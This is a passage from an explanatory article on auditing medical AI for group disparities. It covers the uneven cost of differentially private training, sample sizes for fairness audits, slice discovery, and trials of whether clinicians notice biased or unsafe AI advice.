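3. It adds the gradients together, adds random noise in proportion to *C*, and divides by the number of examples.
4. It updates the weights and adds the step's privacy cost to a running total.

Clipping limits how far one person's data can move the weights, and the noise hides most of what remains.

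Suppose a model has two weights, one useful for each group, and a batch contains four patients. Three are in group A and have the gradient (0.8, 0). The fourth is in group B, where the model still makes large errors, and has the gradient (0, 5). The bound *C* is 1, and the noise added to each sum has a standard deviation of 0.8.

| | Group A's weight | Group B's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | 0.60 | 1.25 |
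| Average after clipping | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Typical size of the noise | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Ordinary training would move group B's weight about twice as far as group A's. After clipping, it moves less than half as far, and the noise is nearly as large as the remaining signal.

### Which groups pay for privacy

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, used handwritten digits to measure how differentially private training affects accuracy on a rare class. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left about 6,000 of each other digit, so a batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. Compared with ordinary training, private training with an ε of 6.23 lowered accuracy from 97% to 77% on 8s and from 99% to 98% on 2s.

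Clipping alone and noise alone each gave 93% accuracy on 8s, the rare digit. Using both lowered that accuracy much further, because clipping made the gradients from 8s too small to stand out from the noise. Training for longer did not close the gap.

Privacy-preserving training also reduced accuracy more for darker-skinned people in a network that classified gender from photographs of 29,500 lighter-skinned and 500 darker-skinned people. In a dataset of 60,000 tweets in standard English and 1,000 in African-American English, it reduced accuracy more on the African-American English tweets. The tweet result is weak evidence about real text, because the researchers made the task easier by adding to most tweets an emoji that gave away the right answer.

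Privacy-preserving training did not always put small groups at a disadvantage. In a test on plant and animal photographs, the private network still did well on reptiles, which were fairly rare. A private language model trained on Reddit posts did better than the ordinary one for users with very small vocabularies, because it favoured the most common words.

Later theory explains some of these exceptions. Esipova, Ashari Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, build on a formula by Tran and colleagues for the extra loss that a group suffers at each training step. Its main terms are

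extra loss from clipping ≈ *η* × *g*ₛ · (*g* − *ḡ*),

extra loss from noise ≈ ½ × *η*² × *C*² × *σ*² × *H*ₛ.

Here *η* is the learning rate, *g*ₛ is the average gradient of group *s*, and *g* and *ḡ* are the batch's average gradients before and after clipping. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. *σ* is the noise level, and *H*ₛ measures the curvature of the group's loss as the weights change.

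In the example with four patients, *g* − *ḡ* is (0, 1), so clipping adds nothing to group A's loss and adds 5*η* to group B's. Neither term directly includes the size of the group. A group is at risk if its gradients are large or its loss curves sharply, which often happens in small groups but can also happen in large ones. Large input values can also cause large gradients, so the way a developer scales the data may affect a group's risk.

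Esipova and colleagues argue that clipping does the most harm by changing the direction of the update. In their own test with too few 8s, a network trained with updates of the wrong length reached 93.5% accuracy on 8s, while one trained with updates in the wrong direction reached 84.1%. Neither network had added noise. A higher learning rate can make up for short steps, but steps in the wrong direction keep moving the network away from parameters that suit the rare group. Esipova and colleagues consider noise less serious because its errors tend to cancel out. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier digit experiment, where clipping alone lowered accuracy on 8s by 4 points and adding noise lowered it by another 16, although the settings were different.

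### Sharing the cost more evenly

To fix this, Esipova and colleagues shrink all the gradients in a batch by the same factor instead of shortening only the long ones. In the example, dividing every gradient by 5 gives an average of (0.12, 0.25), which points in the same direction as the original. The noise is still 0.20, so group A's signal is now smaller than the noise. Even so, they report that the method, which needs no group labels, reduced the accuracy lost to privacy for every group, as well as the differences between groups.

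If group labels are available, the developer can draw people from small groups more often during training. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov warned that this breaks the usual privacy guarantee, because those people's records influence training more often. Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (*What You See is What You Get*, 2022) solved this by calculating the guarantee for the most frequently drawn records. On CelebA, with ε between 2 and 12, their method reduced the accuracy gap between groups by 40 to 60 points and lowered overall accuracy by about 8 points. It worked badly on photographs of plants and animals, probably because the smallest group was so small that the method had to draw its images very often, which weakened the privacy guarantee.

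Private training may also make gaps easier to detect. An ordinary network can memorise its few training images of blond men and still fail on new ones, so the gap may hardly show in the training data. Kulynych and colleagues prove that private training limits the average difference between a model's behaviour on training data and on new data to

(e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

With a negligible δ, the theorem's bound on the difference is 46 percentage points when ε is 1 and more than 99 when ε is 8, so at common privacy settings it rules out almost no possible difference. In the CelebA experiments, however, the difference for the worst-served group shrank as privacy became stronger.

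Privacy noise does not always widen gaps in error between groups. Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) note in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* that when a private method generates artificial records, there is no general way to predict whether the noise will widen or narrow these gaps.

### Private training on medical images

The medical results are more reassuring than the digit experiment. In *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) trained networks on 193,311 chest X-rays from a German hospital and 1,625 abdominal CT scans. The private X-ray model's AUROC was 97% of the ordinary model's. Private training largely did not increase disparities by age, sex or other illnesses, although there were signs that performance fell more for difficult diagnoses and subgroups.

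*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review, finds that the effect of differential privacy on groups depends heavily on context and that most studies measure it at only one privacy level. Generalising from individual results would therefore be risky. The overall loss of accuracy also varies. In the review, a chest CT model's accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 97.4% at an ε of 8, while a skin-image model's fell from 69% to 61% at an ε of 10 and to about 43% at an ε of 3.

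One reason for the differences may be where training starts. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, trained the same architecture on five chest X-ray datasets, with 591,884 images in total, from five sets of starting weights. They compared ordinary training with strict privacy (ε of at most 1). The age gap is the difference in AUROC between the best- and worst-served of three age groups, and the worst group is the lowest-scoring of the three age groups and two sexes:

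| Starting weights | Age gap, ordinary and private | Worst group's AUROC, private | Worst group's loss from privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on chest X-rays | 0.039, 0.044 | 0.782 | 0.059 |
| Trained privately on chest X-rays | 0.061, 0.072 | 0.697 | 0.093 |
| Trained on web images without labels | 0.050, 0.062 | 0.663 | 0.156 |
| Trained on ImageNet | 0.066, 0.062 | 0.613 | 0.177 |
| Random | 0.048, 0.036 | 0.498 | 0.114 |

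The network with random starting weights had the smallest age gap under privacy-preserving training, but only because it was little better than guessing for every age group. An auditor comparing only the gaps would have picked the worst model. The researchers recommend reporting the worst group's performance alongside the gap.

Pretraining on chest X-rays gave the best results for the worst-served group, usually patients aged 70 or over, and kept the age gap from growing much under privacy-preserving training. The German study also used this pretraining, which may partly explain why its gaps stayed small. However, under privacy-preserving training, the networks pretrained on chest X-rays also used half the learning rate of the others, so pretraining may not account for all of the difference.

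The best starting weights came from 153,255 X-rays of other patients, whose images had no privacy protection. Also protecting those patients lowered the worst group's AUROC from 0.782 to 0.697 and widened the age gap from 0.044 to 0.072.

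## What statistical tests of a model's outputs can find

Researchers who study compression can compare many networks, but an outside auditor usually has only the outputs of one finished model. The auditor can use those outputs to find a gap between groups if they know who belongs to which group, have reliable answers to check against, and have data on enough people in each group. For rare groups, the data often covers far too few people.

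### How many cases a comparison needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model misses a disease more often in one group than in another. Only people who have the disease count, because nobody else can be a missed case. Measured rates also vary by chance. The auditor therefore chooses a *significance level*, the chance of reporting a gap when there is none, and a *power*, the chance of detecting a gap of a given size when there is one. The usual choices are 5% and 80%. The number of people with the disease needed in each group is then

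*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two false negative rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. For false negative rates of 10% and 15%,

*n* = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.05² = 683.

A larger gap takes far fewer people. To tell 10% from 30%, the auditor needs only 59 people with the disease in each group.

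*A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2023) gives a more general formula that covers groups of different sizes, several other measures, and a tolerated gap. If a hospital accepts gaps of up to 2 points, the auditor must show that the true gap of 5 points is larger than 2. The last term of the calculation then shrinks from 0.05² to 0.03², and the audit needs about 1,900 people with the disease in each group.

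Finding these people is the hard part. If 5% of patients have the disease and the smaller group makes up 3% of patients, only 15 in every 10,000 patients are ill members of that group. An auditor would need records from about 455,000 patients to find 683 of them. Those records would also include about 22,000 ill people from the larger group, and using all of them partly makes up for the shortage. If the smaller group has the higher false negative rate, about 273,000 patients would then be enough, by the formula of Singh and colleagues.

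A clinician with 2,000 patients a year sees about three ill members of the smaller group each year. If the model's false negative rate for them is 15% instead of 10%, it misses one more of the clinician's patients about every seven years.

Published checks often use much less data. *Same Model, Different People* compares true positive rates by race in one diabetes dataset, where one group had 43 hospital readmissions from 38 patients and another had 31 from 24. If a model detects about half of such cases, an audit of this size would miss even a 30-point gap about one time in five. *Development of a stacking model for personalized treatment of Crohn's disease* reports 100% accuracy for patients aged 40 or over but sensibly draws no conclusion about fairness. There were only four such patients, and four correct predictions are compatible with a true accuracy of 40%.

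The usual ways of calculating a margin of error can also fail in very small groups. One of them, the bootstrap, recalculates a result on many random resamples of the data. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) warns that it is unreliable for extremely small samples. *meval* (2025), a toolbox for comparing patient groups, switches to a different method for AUROC's margin of error in groups of 50 or fewer.

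### When a test finds nothing, or too much

Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) point out in *KAISEN* that an audit can find no gap for at least three reasons: there is no gap, the auditor examined the wrong features, or the group was too small. The result looks the same in each case unless the auditor also reports the smallest gap the test could reliably have detected.

*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) reports a company's audit of its own software, which is used in deciding whether a health insurer will approve a treatment. Error rates differed by no more than one percentage point between any of the groups compared. The audit had enough data to detect a 5-point gap by sex, age or socioeconomic status, but it had limited statistical power for race. The small difference by race is therefore weaker evidence of equal treatment than the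 equally small difference by sex, although the margin of error for race stayed within 5 points.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends recording the question as unresolved when a group is too small for a clear result. If someone suspects harm in such a group, the auditor should use other kinds of evidence, such as which features the model uses and how people make decisions with it.

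Results close to a pass mark can also change easily. In *Same Model, Different People*, changes in how a computer ran the same models reversed 6 of the 17 verdicts whose margin of error included the pass mark, and none of the 43 whose margin excluded it. A margin of error doesn't account for retraining with a different random seed.

Auditors can also find gaps that do not exist. Hospital patients often have several X-rays, and if a model wrongly flags one of them, it will probably flag the others. Ten images of one patient are therefore much weaker evidence than one image from each of ten patients. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* measured this effect by shuffling the recorded race among patients, so that any remaining gap was due to chance. A test that counted every image separately still found a significant gap in false positive rates 52% of the time. A test that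 resampled whole patients found one 5.2% of the time, close to the intended 5%.

### Thousands of groups

A model may treat women and older people well on average but fail older women. An auditor who checks combinations of ten yes-or-no attributes has 3¹⁰ − 1 = 59,048 groups to test, because a group can require, exclude or ignore each attribute, and ignoring all ten gives the whole population. Testing each group at the 5% level would produce about 2,950 false alarms even if the model treated everyone equally.

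The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 59,048 tests, the level drops to about 0.00000085, and the 1.96 in the sample-size formula becomes 4.92. Telling 10% from 15% then takes about 2,900 ill people in each group instead of 683, a roughly fourfold increase, which is modest for so many tests.

The bigger problem is that most combinations contain very few people. If each of ten attributes splits the population in half, independently of the others, the ten together define 1,024 groups. With a million patients and a disease rate of 5%, each group would contain about 49 ill people.

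A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the groups an auditor flags. At a limit of 5%, about 5 of every 100 flagged groups would be mistakes, on average. That is acceptable for a hospital looking for problems to investigate, but less so for a regulator accusing a company of discrimination. Another approach puts margins of error around all the gaps at once. According to *Targeted Learning for Inference on Data Fairness* (2025), a method of this kind by Cherian and Candès lets auditors both flag the groups a model fails and certify that it works acceptably for others.

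### Why checking one attribute at a time is not enough

*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) describes a model that accepts every Black man and every white woman, and nobody else. If the four combinations of race and sex are equally common, the model accepts half of the applicants of each race and half of each sex. An auditor who checked race and sex separately would find no gap, even though the model rejects every Black woman and every white man.

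To audit combined groups, Kearns and colleagues give each group a score. For false positives, it is

(share of the population who are in the group and do not have the condition) × |group's false positive rate − overall false positive rate|.

If a group's healthy members make up 1% of the population and their false positive rate is 30 percentage points above average, the group scores 0.003 (0.01 × 0.30). A group whose healthy members make up 30% of the population, with a false positive rate one point above average, gets the same score.

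Because of this weighting, the number of records needed to estimate every group's score grows roughly in proportion to the number of attributes, even though the number of groups grows exponentially. But the weighting also makes small groups count for little, so an audit that estimated each score to within 0.01 could easily overlook the 1% group and its 30-point gap.

The search can also take too long. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a group with a high score is equivalent to *weak agnostic learning*, a known problem in machine learning. Suppose the auditor tries to predict which healthy people the model will flag, using only race, sex and other protected attributes. Any rule that does this better than always making the same guess identifies a group with a gap, and any group with a large enough gap provides such a rule. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no efficient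 method can find these rules in every case, even if the groups are simple combinations of attributes.

A computer can check all 59,048 groups defined by ten attributes, but 30 attributes define more than 200 trillion. Searching that many groups for a badly treated one is hard in the worst case, though ordinary learning methods often work well on such problems. Kearns and colleagues used regression to search data on 1,994 US communities, with 18 attributes related to race. The search worked well enough for them to train models with much smaller gaps. But if such a search finds nothing, it may still have missed a gap.

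### Missing group labels

Even approved AI medical devices often come without group information. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of devices approved in the United States. Fewer than 4% came with information on race or ethnicity, and fewer than 19% came with results by age group.

Research datasets can also lack the group labels needed to compare groups. *BenchX* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 85,355 CT scans to test cancer detection in different groups, but the patient's race was unknown for 64.5% of them. It left these scans out of its comparisons by race. Two of its six sources did not record race, so the racial gaps it reports describe only some of the hospitals.

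Auditors sometimes guess group membership from a proxy, such as surname or postcode. Wrong guesses mix the groups together and usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose a model misses 10% of ill people in group A and 20% in group B. Of the ill people whom the auditor assigns to group B, 70% really belong to it, and of those assigned to group A, 95% do. If the wrong guesses have nothing to do with the model's errors, the auditor will measure

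- 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 20% = 10.5% for group A, and
- 0.70 × 20% + 0.30 × 10% = 17% for group B.

The 10-point gap has become 6.5 points. Detecting it now takes 437 ill people in each group instead of 197.

Some institutions keep group labels from their model developers and have a separate compliance team tell them how large the gap in acceptance rates is. Hamman, Chen and Dutta (2022), in *Can Querying for Bias Leak Protected Attributes?*, show that these reported gaps can reveal the labels. Suppose a test set has 400 men and 100 women, and the developers submit two models that differ only in that the second accepts one more applicant. Accepting a man raises the men's rate by 1/400, while accepting a woman raises the women's rate by 1/100, so the change in the gap reveals the applicant's sex. Hamman and colleagues propose adding random noise to each reported gap, which protects the labels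 but makes the measurement less precise.

### Reference labels with the same bias

Measured error rates are only as accurate as the answers that the auditor treats as correct. Suppose 100 people in each of two groups have a disease, but doctors have diagnosed 90 of them in group A and only 60 in group B. A model that flags exactly the diagnosed patients has a false negative rate of 0% in both groups according to the medical records, but its true rates are 10% in group A and 40% in group B. A better model that also found the 40 undiagnosed people in group B would look worse, because the auditor would count them as false positives.

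Roy and colleagues describe a case that Obermeyer and colleagues published in 2019. A widely used program predicted patients' future healthcare costs and treated high costs as a sign of medical need. Black patients received lower scores than equally ill white patients, probably because less had been spent on their care. An audit that compared predicted costs with actual costs could have found the program accurate for both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing patients' scores with how ill they were.

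To find such bias, the auditor needs a reference that does not depend on the decisions or instruments under suspicion. Pulse oximeters, for example, estimate blood oxygen through the skin. Researchers compared their readings with blood samples and found that the oximeters missed dangerously low oxygen three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. An audit that treated the oximeter readings as correct could not have found this.

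### Choosing the measure

Different measures can give opposite answers about which group a model treats worse, as they did for blond men and women, so an audit should use the measure that matches the harm. Roy and colleagues choose measures for several hospital systems by considering what happens after each kind of error. A sepsis alarm that misses a patient can delay antibiotics, and in septic shock each hour of delay is associated with a drop in survival of roughly 7.6%. They therefore recommend comparing missed cases between groups while holding the overall rate of alarms fixed. For a model that predicts death in hospital, false positives may matter as much, because a wrong prediction can lead doctors to talk to a family about ending treatment too early.

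An auditor who calculates ten measures and reports only the worst one is running ten tests. Choosing one measure before looking at the results avoids this.

### One threshold for everyone

Two groups can have different error rates even if the model ranks patients equally well within each. Suppose every patient in group B gets a score 0.1 lower than a comparable patient in group A. Within each group, ill patients score above healthy ones just as often, so the AUROC is the same for both groups. But at a shared threshold of 0.5, the model misses more ill patients in group B and raises fewer false alarms there.

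*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* tests how common this is. The researchers took 13 publicly available *encoders*, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on the output of each. This gave 117 chest X-ray models, each for one encoder and one finding, plus 16 models for skin and eye images. Each model had one threshold for all patients, set to catch 80% of positive cases in a validation set. Two of the hospitals had recorded patients' race:

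| X-ray models with a significant racial gap | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| In AUROC | 0 of 117 | 0 of 117 |
| In false positive rate | 107 of 117 | 54 of 117 |
| Median gap in false positives per 100 healthy X-rays | 12 | 6 |

Comparing men and women gave similar results. Many models had significantly different false positive rates for the two sexes in four of the five datasets tested, but AUROC differed significantly in only one dataset, mostly for detecting an enlarged heart.

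A group with a lower false positive rate could still be worse off. Among patients under 40 in the first hospital, the typical model wrongly flagged 13 of 100 healthy X-rays from Hispanic patients and 28 of 100 from white patients. But it also caught only 50% of positive cases in Hispanic patients, compared with 70% in white patients. An auditor who looked only at false positives would have concluded that the models favoured Hispanic patients.

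The gap hardly depended on the encoder. The researchers trained 22 more with different methods and data, including a racially balanced set of X-rays, and the median gap in false positives stayed at about 9 or 10 per 100. It was 9 even for an encoder with random, untrained weights. The threshold is also a design choice, and a hospital can change it without retraining anything. The researchers did not test other thresholds, but Roy and colleagues found that using a separate threshold for each group narrowed the gap in all 48 of their runs on synthetic patient data.

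The AUROC result is less certain than the zeros in the table suggest. In the first hospital, the median racial gap in AUROC was 0.060, and a typical model would have needed a gap of about 0.082 to reach significance. When the researchers pooled patients from all the hospitals, 40 of the 117 models had significant racial gaps in AUROC. They attribute this to the different racial mix of each hospital, which can make a difference between hospitals look like a difference between races. But the pooled data also included more patients, so some of these gaps may have been too small to detect in one hospital.

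### Changing only the stated group

If a model reads text, an auditor can change "a 45-year-old man" to "a 45-year-old woman", keep the rest of the case the same and compare the two answers. Any consistent difference must come from that change.

Such a *paired test* needs far fewer cases. Let *b* be the share of cases that the model gets right in the first version and wrong in the second, and *c* the share for which the reverse is true. The number of cases needed is about

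*n* = 7.85 × [*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²] / (*b* − *c*)².

If *b* is 6% and *c* is 1%, the error rates of the two versions differ by 5 points, as in the earlier example. The auditor needs about 212 cases, each in two versions, instead of 683 ill people from each group. Some cases are much harder than others, which adds noise to an ordinary comparison but mostly cancels out in a paired test, because both versions of a case are equally hard. The auditor also no longer has to find ill members of a rare group, since any suitable case can name any group, and this saves even more work than the smaller sample does.

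In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six language models 150 medical exam questions. They asked each question as written and then with six different openings, each describing the patient as a white, Black or Hispanic man or woman. The model's answer differed from its answer to the original question in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons, or 20.3%. The most stable model changed 16.0% of its answers.

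These figures do not measure racial or sexual bias directly. If a question did not already open with an age, the added sentence made the patient 45 years old, even when the case was about a newborn. Language models can also give different answers to the same question when it is repeated. A changed answer counts the same whether it helps or harms the patient. Deb Purkayastha and colleagues call the experiment a stress test for this reason. Comparing two openings that differ in a single word, and running each several times, would come closer to isolating the effect of the stated group.

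Even a perfect paired test measures only how the model reacts to the label. Suppose women with heart attacks describe different symptoms from men, and a model has learned only the symptoms that men describe. Changing "man" to "woman" in the text would not change its answers, so the model would pass the test but still miss heart attacks more often in women. A gap caused by simplicity bias would often be of this kind, because changing the label doesn't make a case easier or harder. A paired test can also flag a difference that is medically justified, because some diseases are much more common in one sex.

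### Searching for groups with high error

*Slice discovery* looks for groups that nobody has labelled. A "slice" is a set of examples with something in common, such as X-rays taken from the side. The method of Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, has three steps:

1. A separate network, trained on pairs of images and captions, turns each image into a list of numbers, so that similar images have similar numbers.
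2. A clustering program groups images that look alike and on which the audited model makes similar errors.
3. The program searches for the phrase that best describes each cluster.

Unlike a comparison of compressed and uncompressed networks, this takes only one model. The auditor needs its predictions but not its weights.

To measure how well such methods work, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each test, a model did badly on a known slice of the data because the slice was rare, had many wrong labels or lacked a feature that the model used as a shortcut. Their own method, Domino, found the slice in 36% of the tests, while earlier methods found it in at most 23%. Domino also produced the slice's exact name in 35% of the tests.

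These scores may overstate how well the methods work. The researchers scored each method by its best-matching cluster, but an auditor of a real model would not know which cluster that is. They also looked only at the ten images most typical of the cluster, so a method could score well and still miss most of the slice. *CB-SLICE* (2026) presents a newer method and argues for judging clusters by their purity, because one broad group can contain several separate problems. For instance, errors on blond men might split into errors on young men and errors on men with rosy cheeks.

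Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, ran a similar test with chest X-rays. They deliberately trained models to fail on one kind of image, which made up 20% of the test set. The table gives the share of that kind of image among the ten most typical images in the best cluster. "No search" is its share of all the model's errors.

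| Planted failure | No search | Search using images | Search using scan records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut based on tubes and other devices | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Too few side views of ill patients in training | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.91 |
| Wrong labels on frontal views | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

The 0.91 is less impressive than it looks because the scan records include each image's view. For wrong labels, searching the images was no better than looking at all the errors, and more than half of the searches that used only scan records found no valid cluster. Results improved when the planted group made up 30% of the test set, so slice discovery also performs poorly on small groups.

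Bissoto and colleagues ran the largest recent medical test, using 223,228 chest X-rays and a model that detects an enlarged heart. Their version of Domino divided the test images into 15 groups, and the model's accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across them. Across groups defined by recorded attributes, such as age and race, accuracy ranged from roughly 80% to 95%. In one of the groups Domino found, which contained many men with a high body mass index, the model detected only 10% of enlarged hearts.

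That comparison exaggerates what the search achieved. The clustering uses the model's own scores, so it tends to put high-scoring images together. In such a group the model predicts "enlarged heart" nearly every time, so it catches almost every true case and wrongly flags almost everyone else. This happened in the group with 61% accuracy, where the model caught 98% of the true cases but correctly cleared only 2% of the healthy ones. That group was also the only one whose AUROC differed significantly from that of the remaining images.

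The discovered groups were most strongly linked to how the image was taken, such as the direction of the X-ray beam, and often did not correspond to groups of people. Sex had only a mild influence on five of the 15 groups. Some groups had no clear explanation. Two groups with similar recorded characteristics differed by 24 percentage points in the share of enlarged hearts that the model detected. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) describes this as a general problem with slice discovery, since doctors may not be able to tell what the members of a discovered group have in common.

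The result also depends on the network that turns images into numbers. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced a general-purpose network with one trained on medical images, four of the 15 groups were linked to lung disease, compared with none before. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) warns that networks learn to ignore differences in how images were taken, so clustering their features can miss failures caused by those differences.

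Auditors have to confirm the results of any such search on new patients. As Kearns and colleagues note, if an auditor may define the group after seeing the errors, every imperfect model is unfair to the group of people it got wrong. Bissoto and colleagues avoided this by finding the groups in one set of images and measuring accuracy in another. They also noticed that one group with low accuracy contained many patients with pacemakers, and retrained the model to do better on that group. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for ill and healthy patients) rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on images with pacemakers, but only 200 test images had pacemaker labels, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

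## Whether clinicians notice a biased model

Clinicians who use a model every day might notice a problem without a statistical audit, which may need hundreds of ill patients from each group. Regulators have hoped that they would. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. In experiments, clinicians reject some bad advice, especially when it is extreme, but follow a lot of it. Researchers have hardly tested whether clinicians can tell that a model's errors mainly affect one group.

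### Three abilities that are easy to confuse

Suppose a model gives high pneumonia scores to too many patients over 80. A doctor who uses it might do any of the following:

- reject one bad recommendation, for example by ignoring a high score for an 85-year-old with clear lungs and no fever;
- suspect the model in general, with a fair idea of how often it is wrong;
- recognise the group gap, by realising that the model is wrong more often for patients over 80 than for younger ones.

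A doctor who ignores a biased model's score for an 85-year-old may put it down to an ordinary mistake and not notice that the model performs worse for older patients. A doctor who distrusts the model in general may also ignore its good advice about younger patients. A hospital can fix the model, or stop using it for older patients, only if somebody recognises the gap between groups. Recognising it requires comparing many patients whose true diagnoses are known, and one doctor rarely sees enough of them.

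### The 2023 trial of a deliberately biased model

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran a randomised experiment on whether clinicians notice a biased model, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in December 2023. The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. In an online survey, they read about patients with acute respiratory failure, whose lungs cannot get enough oxygen into the blood. Each case included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely each patient was to have pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease.

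According to The Hospitalist, the first two of the nine cases came without help, the next six with an AI model's scores and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. In three of the six AI cases, the scores came from a standard model, and in the other three they came from a deliberately biased one. Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate* describes two of the biases. One made a diagnosis of pneumonia much more likely if the patient was over 80, and another gave patients with obesity falsely high scores for heart failure.

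About half the clinicians (226) also saw an explanation whenever a score reached 50 out of 100. The explanation was a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that most affected the score. The biased pneumonia model was actually a network the researchers had trained to predict age, so its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought these explanations were obvious and had expected clinicians to stop relying on the model when they saw them.

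The clinicians' diagnostic accuracy was as follows:

| Help from AI | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Standard model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5) without heatmaps and by 9.1 points (4.9 to 13.2) with them. Most of the loss without heatmaps came from diagnosing conditions that patients did not have, the same kind of error that the two known biases pushed toward. Live Science reports that clinicians chose the correct treatment 70.3% of the time on their own and 55.1% of the time with the biased model.

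With the biased model, heatmaps improved accuracy by an estimated 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to +7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have lowered accuracy slightly, had no effect, or recovered up to nearly two thirds of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost. They almost certainly did not recover the full loss.

But there is little sign that any benefit came from exposing the bias. Clinicians with heatmaps were also 1.5 points more accurate when they used the standard model. If the heatmaps had helped people catch the biased model, the gain with that model should have been much larger, but it was similar, at 2.3 points. Neither estimate is precise.

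The trial measured how well clinicians rejected individual bad recommendations. Miliard, in *JAMA research*, quotes the researchers as saying that explanations "did not help clinicians recognize systematically biased AI models", which goes further than the outcome they measured. A clinician could have noticed that the heatmap was on the bones, ignored the score and still got a hard case wrong. Another could have reached the right diagnosis from the laboratory results without looking at the heatmap. Each clinician saw only three biased cases, too few to work out from the scores that one group was getting more wrong diagnoses.

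Clinicians might do better if they knew what to look for. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics. The trial also included no radiologists, who have more practice reading X-rays. But it was an online survey, and the time pressure of a hospital ward would probably make matters worse, according to an accompanying editorial.

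### Unsafe advice in intensive care

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a computer's answer without looking for evidence against it. Three papers by one research group at Imperial College London examine how intensive-care doctors respond to AI advice on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctors chose doses of fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

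The first experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), involved 86 intensive-care doctors. An AI suggestion shifted their fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres an hour compared with those of doctors who had no suggestion. When the suggestion came with an explanation, a list of the patient data that had influenced the AI most, the shift was 85. Doctors who said the explanations were more useful followed the advice no more or less closely than the others. The experiment measured the influence of AI advice in general and included no deliberately bad advice, so it tested none of the three abilities. The paper cites a study of 50 general practitioners in which only 10% correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

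Doctors did much better in a realistic simulation. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive-care physicians in a mock ward with a patient mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician chose doses for six patients, then saw doses that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers had written these themselves and made the doses for two of the patients unsafe. They asked each physician whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

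The physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The paper's headline figure of 92% also counts physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion. The nurse tried to change the physicians' decisions with scripted comments and succeeded only 5% of the time.

These figures probably overstate how well doctors would do with a real system. The unsafe doses were extreme, and Festor and colleagues accept that this may have made them easier to reject. They had also told the physicians that nobody had yet tested the AI in real use. A model with a group gap will often make less extreme mistakes, such as scoring many women somewhat too low.

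Stopping 29% of safe advice also matters if a hospital wants to use doctors' objections to find bad recommendations. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, these physicians would stop about 42 of them, along with about 276 of the 950 safe ones, so only 13% of their objections would concern unsafe advice. Many of the other objections might be reasonable disagreements, since the best doses for sepsis are unknown.

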